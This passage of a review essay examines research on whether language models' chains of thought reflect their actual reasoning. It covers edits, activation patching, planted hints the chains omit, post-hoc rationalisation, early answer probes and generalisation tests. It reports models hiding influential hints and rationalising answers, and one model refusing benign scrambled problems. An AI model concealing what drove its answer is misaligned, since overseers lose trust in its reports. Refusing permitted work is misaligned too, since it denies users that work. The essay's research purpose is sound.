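Because patching gave a lower figure than text edits, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the model relies on its steps. Text edits give only indirect evidence of what happens inside a network, a limitation that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. But the patch may have been a weaker intervention. The first eight layers still held information about "Grunkum", where later tokens could attend to it. Even patching the original fact in the prompt, which the model needed for its answer, succeeded only 83% of the time. The true figure could therefore be closer to the one from text edits.

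For Qwen3-4B, patching worked about equally well however many look-ups the problem needed. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching's success rate fell from 68.4% with two look-ups to 29.7% with six. The researchers take this to mean that the smaller model's steps become mere narration on longer problems. The model may instead have used the altered step but made a mistake in a later one, which would also count as a failure. The success rate of text edits must have fallen steeply too, because it was never more than 19 points higher than that of patching.

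The task also encourages models to depend on their steps, because the prompt required them to write down every intermediate result and stored knowledge was no help with the made-up names. The results show that models can rely on what they write, but not how often they do so on ordinary questions.

### Dependence on harder problems

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies more on its chain of thought when it can't solve a problem without one. Jia and Mu tested this idea on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation, and others introduced a false claim, such as ruling out the correct option.

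The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. The figures in brackets are its accuracy on each set of questions before any alteration.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

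Gemma and Llama were misled more often on tasks that were harder for them. The third model, trained to reason, recovered from most errors and showed this pattern less clearly. Its results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers used only its longer chains.

Jia and Mu at first altered only numbers in the GSM8K chains, so the difference between tasks could have come from the kind of error. To check, they also inserted false claims into Gemma's GSM8K chains, and only 6.5% led to wrong answers. Numerical changes to difficult multi-step arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. The rate also varied among MMLU subjects, even though they all used the same format and the same kinds of alteration. Gemma was misled 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts.

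The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain because Jia and Mu mostly relied on automatic methods to classify the outcomes. On a random sample, these methods counted 44% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations as following the error, but human annotators counted only 24%. The human figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three tasks remained the same.

A wrong answer on a hard problem may also have little to do with the content of the altered step, because any disturbance could make a model fail when it can only just solve the problem. Jia and Mu found that misled models tended to repeat words from the altered step, which is evidence that they had taken in its content. A test would be more convincing if researchers predicted the new answer before running it.

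When the model does recover, it may have ignored the altered step or read and rejected it. The difference matters because a model that rejects a false step is using what it read, but it is hard to tell which happened. Among the continuations that didn't follow the error, the share classified as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the judging model's instructions were worded.

A model may ignore one written step but depend on the next. If an experimenter changes a step to "da = 82", for example, the model might continue with "3 × 81 = 243" and answer 164. It has ignored the altered step without comment, but it may still have needed to write 243 to reach its answer.

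### Making the model answer at once

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also altered a step and deleted everything after it, but they didn't let the model continue the chain. They measured the model's confidence by its margin, the difference between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other. For longer answers, they used only the first token. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that the model loses:

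confidence lost = 100 × (margin with the full chain − margin after the alteration) / |margin with the full chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the model has lost 75% of its confidence. A negative result means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the alteration.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost 96.7% of its margin and Gemma-2-9B lost 61.5%. On a set of logic problems about invented creatures, Gemma was right 99% of the time, but its margin grew by 52.5%. Ye and colleagues infer that the model had already worked out the answer and that the chain distracted it. In some cases, the alteration itself might also have contributed to the growth. One example replaces "Every wumpus is a zumpus" with "No wumpus is a zumpus", and this denial could make the answer "False" more likely whether or not that answer follows logically.

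The researchers also looked for the step whose alteration did the most damage. They report that it usually comes 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little, though their individual results range from the fifth of eight steps to the last of 16. They acknowledge that altering a late step may have little effect because the earlier steps were already enough for the answer. Jia and Mu found that earlier alterations did more damage. Those made a quarter of the way through caused wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those made three quarters of the way through.

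The two studies' GSM8K results also appear to conflict. Both tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Jia and Mu found that altered steps rarely changed the models' answers, while Ye and colleagues found large losses of confidence. The studies used different measures, and they also differed in procedure. Jia and Mu let the model continue after the altered step, so it could still write the correct calculation, while Ye and colleagues made it answer without the remaining steps. A model's answer may therefore survive an error in almost any one step and still depend on the model writing a correct calculation somewhere in the chain.

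## Whether the reasoning is written after the answer is settled

If a model's answer of 164 is in effect fixed before it writes "da = 81", the derivation may be sound and still have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers look for such post-hoc reasoning in two ways. Some look for a cause of the answer that the chain of thought leaves out, such as a hint in the prompt. Others measure how early in the chain the answer can be read from the model's activations, or obtained by making the model stop reasoning and answer. Concluding from either kind of result that the model made no inference requires a separate argument.

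### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early test by Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's group reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their chains of thought, the models argued for whichever option they had chosen and never mentioned its position.

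Those models came before reasoning models. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025, counting only questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a more worrying class of hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% and 19% respectively. VentureBeat reports that the models mentioned hints less often on harder tasks.

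Training a model to reason does seem to make it report more of what influences it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by James Chua and Owain Evans, found that reasoning models mentioned such cues much more often than other models did. Barez and colleagues put the rates at 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model. R1's rate was 20 points higher than in Anthropic's study, so these percentages probably depend heavily on which hints and questions the researchers choose.

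### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

An experimenter who plants a hint knows what the chain should have mentioned, but most prompts contain no such hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated causes without adding any. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, so the answer to exactly one question in each pair is "yes".

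One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. The same reasoning implies "yes" for the reversed question, but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its reasoning was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

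For the main results, each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same kind, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against this leaning.

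By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, the highest rate among 15 models from the leading developers. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 1.84% without a long chain of thought and 0.04%, or two pairs, with one. A much larger token limit raised the latter rate slightly. The model then wrote longer chains and invented reasons for answers to some questions it had declined to answer under the smaller limit for lack of information.

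Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization. On their interpretation, the question's wording biases the model towards "yes" or "no", and the chain then justifies that answer. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer. But the wording might instead affect which date the model retrieves. The answer would then follow from that date, and the chain could accurately report the model's reasoning even if the date was wrong. The researchers think rationalization is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the chain began, but they say they haven't established what causes what.

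The percentages don't measure how often models rationalise. The method detects an unstated leaning only when it produces wrong answers, so it misses the half of the questions that a model leaning towards "no" gets right for a bad reason. The lowest rates are also uncertain. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 24% of the flagged pairs no longer met the criteria.

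The study also found unstated shortcuts on hard mathematics problems. A model would reach the correct answer by a step that didn't follow and present that step as part of a proof. When asked about the step separately, the same model labeled it illogical.

### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues consider findings like these a serious problem for using chains of thought as explanations. They sampled 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 244 treated the text as a way to interpret the model. They argue that a faithful chain must use sound steps, reach a conclusion that depends on those steps, and disclose the relevant causes. A chain that omits the hint that decided the answer fails the last requirement.

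Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a chain may be incomplete without being false. A network does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. Barez and colleagues also accept that a useful chain need not match the computation one to one, so the disagreement is mainly about how much it matters when a chain leaves out something that changed the answer.

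Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. They then replaced these chains with three dots. If the hint alone had settled the answer, the model should have given the same answer without the chain. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so some of the chains were contributing to the answer. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but the result held when they used only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

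Their next argument is that a model that leaves out a hint once may mention it on another attempt. They sampled each question 128 times and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer, c of which mentioned the hint. They then calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If two of ten chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, approached a score of 0.9 with 16 chains, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains changed the three models' scores very little.

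Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But the score rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the hint, as the example shows, and stays flat for one that almost never does. The score doesn't measure whether the chains that omit the hint are otherwise accurate. Lack of space is also an unlikely explanation for the omissions in Chen and colleagues' study, because the chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, according to TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*.

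Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the original prompt and c the chain written for it (no longer the count in the last formula), and let xₕ and cₕ be the prompt and chain with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

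Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original prompt and chain. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Keeping the original prompt but using the chain written with the hint raises it from 0.1 to 0.5, so the indirect effect, through the text, is 0.4. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the chains didn't mention the hint. Which effect was larger depended on the model, the questions and the hint.

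This agrees with the experiment by Macar and colleagues, who removed a hint but kept the chain written under its influence. Both results show that a chain can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They don't show that the answer was still undecided when the model wrote the chain. A lawyer's argument for a conclusion fixed in advance can persuade a reader who doesn't know why it was chosen. Similarly, a chain written to defend a hinted answer could lead the model to that answer even after the hint is removed.

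Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't mean the rest of the chain is false or had no effect on the answer. But someone who reads the chain to find out why the model chose its answer won't learn that the answer would have been different without the hint.

### How early the answer can be read

A hint test depends on finding a cause that the model doesn't state. Another approach is to track the model's answer as the chain grows. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU and from the harder GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

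They tried to predict the model's final choice from the beginning of each chain in three ways:

- An attention probe read it from the activations. An ordinary probe, which uses the activations at one token, did little better than chance. The attention probe learns which positions matter and combines the activations from all the tokens so far.
- Early answering made the model choose an option at once.
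- A text reader, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the written chain and judged whether it had already indicated an answer. It could reply that the text didn't yet point to one.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the text reader can, the model may be writing as though it were still deciding. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, even though the probe had given the final answer a probability of over 90% from the start.

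To measure performativity, they plotted the accuracy of each method against the fraction of the chain completed and compared the slopes:

performativity = average of |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the text reader's accuracy|

In a simplified example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the chain, while the text reader's rises from 30% to 90%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so performativity, the difference between them, is 0.50. The probe can usually read the answer from the activations before the text reveals it. If both accuracies rise by 60 points at the same pace, performativity is zero.

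| Model and questions | Probe compared with text reader | Early answering compared with text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, R1's answer could often be read near the beginning of its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together, which suggests that R1 was working out its answers as it wrote. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS.

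Performativity measures how quickly the gap between the probe and the text reader closes, not how large it is, so it would be zero even if the text reader stayed 20 points behind throughout. The probe also has to choose an option every time and can benefit from a weak preference, while the text reader can decline to choose. Part of the early gap may therefore reflect guesses that the model had not yet accepted.

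Boppana and colleagues also examined the moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation, like the "aha" that DeepSeek reported. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained about 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. These moments are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, but a weaker one than implied by the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

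The timing was less consistent. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the jump. In one clear case, R1 first favoured an answer based on the rules of the programming language Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

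### The sentence at which the answer settles

To find where a model settles on its answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early answering after every sentence of a chain and recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence most.

In the running example, a model's confidence might be 0.2 after "da = 81", 0.9 after "3 × 81 = 243" and 0.95 after "243 − 79 = 164". The second sentence is then the boundary. The model can do the last subtraction in its activations, so it has settled on 164 before writing it, but it needed the earlier steps to do so.

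Confidence usually rose suddenly in GPT-OSS 20B's chains for the MATH problems, where the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the set of questions, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered most.

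Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains for AIME problems by up to five. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they made the changes after it. With half of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer 27% of the time for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

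The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier part in the context, so the model could still take the answer from it, but when they altered the earlier part, they deleted everything after it. The model also changed its answer in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later part has almost no influence.

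The study also gives good evidence that early sentences can matter. In many chains, GPT-OSS 20B confidently gave one answer when its reasoning was cut short but reached another when allowed to continue, so a confident early answer isn't always settled. Chains with such provisional answers were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens compared with 306), and different chains for the same problem often passed through the same provisional answers. Scalena and colleagues warn that making a model answer may push it to commit when it would otherwise have kept considering the question.

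Their results don't show how often a chain is post-hoc from its first word, because they excluded any question the model could answer correctly without a chain and any chain that raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5.

### Changing an answer before the chain begins

An answer that can be read early doesn't necessarily control what follows, so Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to change it. They gave two-choice questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history, judge whether social behaviour was acceptable and whether sentences about sport were plausible, and decide whether conclusions followed from premises.

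For each task, the researchers took the activations at the last token before the chain. They averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with w. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so random scoring would give 0.5. This probability was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, the task where writing out steps generally helped the models most. Kudo and colleagues likewise found that probes could rarely recover the answer to a two-step arithmetic problem before the chain began.

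Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations at every token it generated. A positive multiple pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than adding a random vector of the same length. At high strengths, random vectors changed about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model were guessing.

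In some chains, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. For example, it wrote that Lionel Messi, the footballer, is a basketball player, and so accepted an implausible sentence about him. In others, it stated true premises but gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

The first kind of case looks like rationalisation, but the intervention might have made the model accept the false premise and then reason correctly from it. In the second kind, the answer departs from the written argument. As Cox and colleagues acknowledge, this could be because the intervention also acted on the answer tokens. Stopping the intervention before the model gives its answer would help to separate these explanations.

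They also replaced some chains with misleading ones. On the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect, this reversed more than half of every model's correct answers. Replacing the chain with dots rarely changed the answer on most tasks. These models had an answer available before the chain and usually didn't need the chain to give it, but a misleading chain could still change that answer. On one reasoning model, the researchers could read the answer early with some success but could seldom change it by steering.

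### An early answer may still be an inference

A probe can show that an answer is present before the chain begins, but not how the model got it. To recognise an anachronism, for instance, a model may have to retrieve the date of an event and the date an object in the statement was invented, then compare the two. It could do this in its activations while processing the question, much as Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It could also rely on a loose association between words and periods. Cox and colleagues' probe would read the answer equally well in either case.

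The same is true when the written account is wrong, as it was when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13. The text isn't an accurate record of where 13 came from. The model may have calculated it from the other two sides, 5 and 12, or remembered the triangle, which appears in many textbooks.

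We can find out whether the model inferred or recalled its early answer by applying the working test to it, changing each premise and checking whether the answer the model gives before writing anything changes as it should. The studies by Boppana, Scalena and Cox and their colleagues measured when an answer appears but didn't vary the premises this way, so they can't distinguish the two.

Post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful chains were more common when the model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without a chain mostly occurred when the belief was strong. Researchers who use an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness may therefore be looking at the wrong questions.

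People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. The result closely resembles what Turpin and colleagues found with reordered options.

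The stocking study doesn't show that people can't make inferences, and unmentioned influences don't by themselves show that language models don't make them. But the comparison isn't evidence that models do make inferences either, since the shoppers didn't infer their preference for the right-hand pair from the quality of the stockings. The two cases also differ because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its chain before it gives its answer, and the chain can still change that answer.

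## Whether the ability carries over to changed and new problems

A model could meet the first two conditions of the working test on the running example but fail when the problem has ten variables instead of two, or when the prompt redefines the plus sign. Researchers test generality, the third condition, by changing a problem that models can already solve, making it longer, or posing one that nobody has solved.

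If a model scores lower after a problem is changed, it may have relied on something the change removed. But the change may also have made the problem harder for any solver, and much of the disagreement about these tests is over which explanation is right.

### Problems the model may have seen

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders look for indirect signs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports one from the AIME, a mathematics competition exam. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but reasoning models did worse on it. The models may have seen more of the 2024 problems in training.

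Researchers can avoid contamination by generating new problems for each test, as *BeyondBench* (2025) does. They can also try to remove the relevant knowledge from the model. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn a well-known algorithm and then gave them a problem that called for it. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network by always continuing from the nearest point it hasn't yet processed. After its first programs failed, a small Qwen model suggested this central idea, but then wrote that it was "the same as Prim's algorithm", which solves a different problem. Unlearning may leave traces of the original algorithm, so even a complete success could depend partly on memory.

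### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they moved addition to base 9, which has no digit 9. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 and a carried 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 does the same, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

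GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance under the new rules, but much worse than under the standard ones. Wu's group asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rules, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole difference. The models had learned something more general than a list of answers, but it worked best under conditions common in their training data. A chess player would also need time to adjust to the new starting position, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a model was reciting.

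Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) designed a test that can separate several influences on one task. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "CAT" becomes "FDW", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places. They looked at how GPT-4's accuracy varied with the size of the shift and with the word to be decoded:

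- If the model relies on memory, it should do unusually well with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common one on the internet.
- If it favours probable text, it should do better when the answer is a likely word or phrase.
- If it works through the alphabet step by step and sometimes slips, it should do worse with larger shifts. But moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so accuracy should recover for the largest shifts.

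With a chain of thought, GPT-4 showed all three patterns. Changing only the probability of the answer could move its accuracy from 26% to 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the model combined memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. The rule determines every letter, so a fully general method would decode nonsense just as well as probable text. Favouring likely words would be sensible if the message were hard to read. Later that year, McCoy and others found that o1 was much more accurate but still did better when the answer was probable text.

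These models are now old, and evidence about newer ones comes mostly from related tests. In 2026, Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in texts, and the best model they tested lost only 3.4 points. But reading a text about invented people is easier than doing arithmetic in base 9, so this result doesn't show how much the drop in performance on unfamiliar rules has shrunk.

### Changed numbers, irrelevant facts and scrambled text

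Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of the school maths problems in GSM8K into templates and filling each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Many models scored lower on the new versions, as we would expect if they had partly memorised the originals. But GPT-4o scored about 95% on both, so it can't have depended much on remembered answers.

A second test added a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 63%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early version of o1, fell from about 95% to 77%.

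This is a failure of premise dependence, since the answer changed when it should have stayed the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues took it as a sign that the models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data. In school problems nearly every number matters, so a model that has learned to use them all will usually be right. A pupil might make the same mistake for the same reason, assuming that the small kiwis matter because the question mentions them.

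*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changed how AIME problems were presented without changing the mathematics. It used 13 reversible alterations, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text back and forth across a grid. In most cases, the prompt explained how to undo the alteration.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly by refusing to answer, perhaps because its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attack. Of the models with public weights, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Golikov and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning is too closely fitted to ordinary text.

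Their results don't fully support this, because a model that can't recover the question can't attempt the mathematics. Models read tokens rather than letters, so breaking up words makes the text much harder to decode. When the text ran horizontally across the grid, Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems and Qwen 16%. When the same text ran vertically, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen to about 1%. A response also counted as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and decoding the text uses some of those tokens.

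They avoided the decoding problem in another experiment, which gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on that problem than when they saw it alone. In the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems and their solutions. So these models could lose accuracy on a problem whose wording hadn't changed, just because of what they had written before it.

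### Riddles without a trick

Scrambling a problem makes it look unfamiliar but leaves the answer the same. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, altering well-known riddles so that they still look familiar but have different answers. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

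They wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who each answered six questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, for all nine on average, and for the people.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
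| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When models got an altered version wrong, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake and take genuine riddles literally.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory helped with the originals and interfered with the altered versions, much as stored facts can interfere with a prompt that contradicts them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude and did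 well on both versions, so memorising a riddle doesn't always lead a model to repeat the original solution.

The study probably exaggerates the problem for models as people now use them. None of the models had its long chain of thought switched on, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The altered riddles also often end with "How is that possible?", which suggests a hidden difficulty. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational because most questions phrased this way have one, but answer that the models still failed to check whether these riddles did. The people in the study read the same wording and usually noticed that there was no trick.

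A model can also reach the right answer using a rule that nobody intended. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a simple transformation and the solver applies it to a new grid. They asked for both the answer and the rule used to find it. When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, although many of the models' rules were right. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images. A model may not have used the rule it states, but a stated rule that fits only the examples is a warning that the model may fail on the next puzzle.

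### The dispute over longer puzzles

Making a problem longer tests whether a model has learned a procedure or only solutions of certain lengths. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles in which a program could check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

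"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, and compared two of them with their non-reasoning counterparts. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the full algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

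The number of moves didn't fully explain which puzzles Claude failed. It almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of the larger versions of this puzzle, so the models had less to learn from.

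Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised several objections:

1. A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed, so the largest puzzles were impossible to complete.
2. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study included such cases and counted them as failures.
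3. Models sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion because the models also fail on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, when the model was far below its token limit. A tendency to shorten long answers could explain an incomplete list of moves, but it doesn't explain an illegal move.

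The short programs don't settle the matter either, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that a model can write from memory. Lawsen's test shows that the models could write the algorithm, while the original experiment tested whether they could carry it out.

There is a simpler explanation for the illegal moves, which is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of finishing is then:

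0.99³¹ ≈ 73% for five disks; 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8% for eight; 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003% for ten

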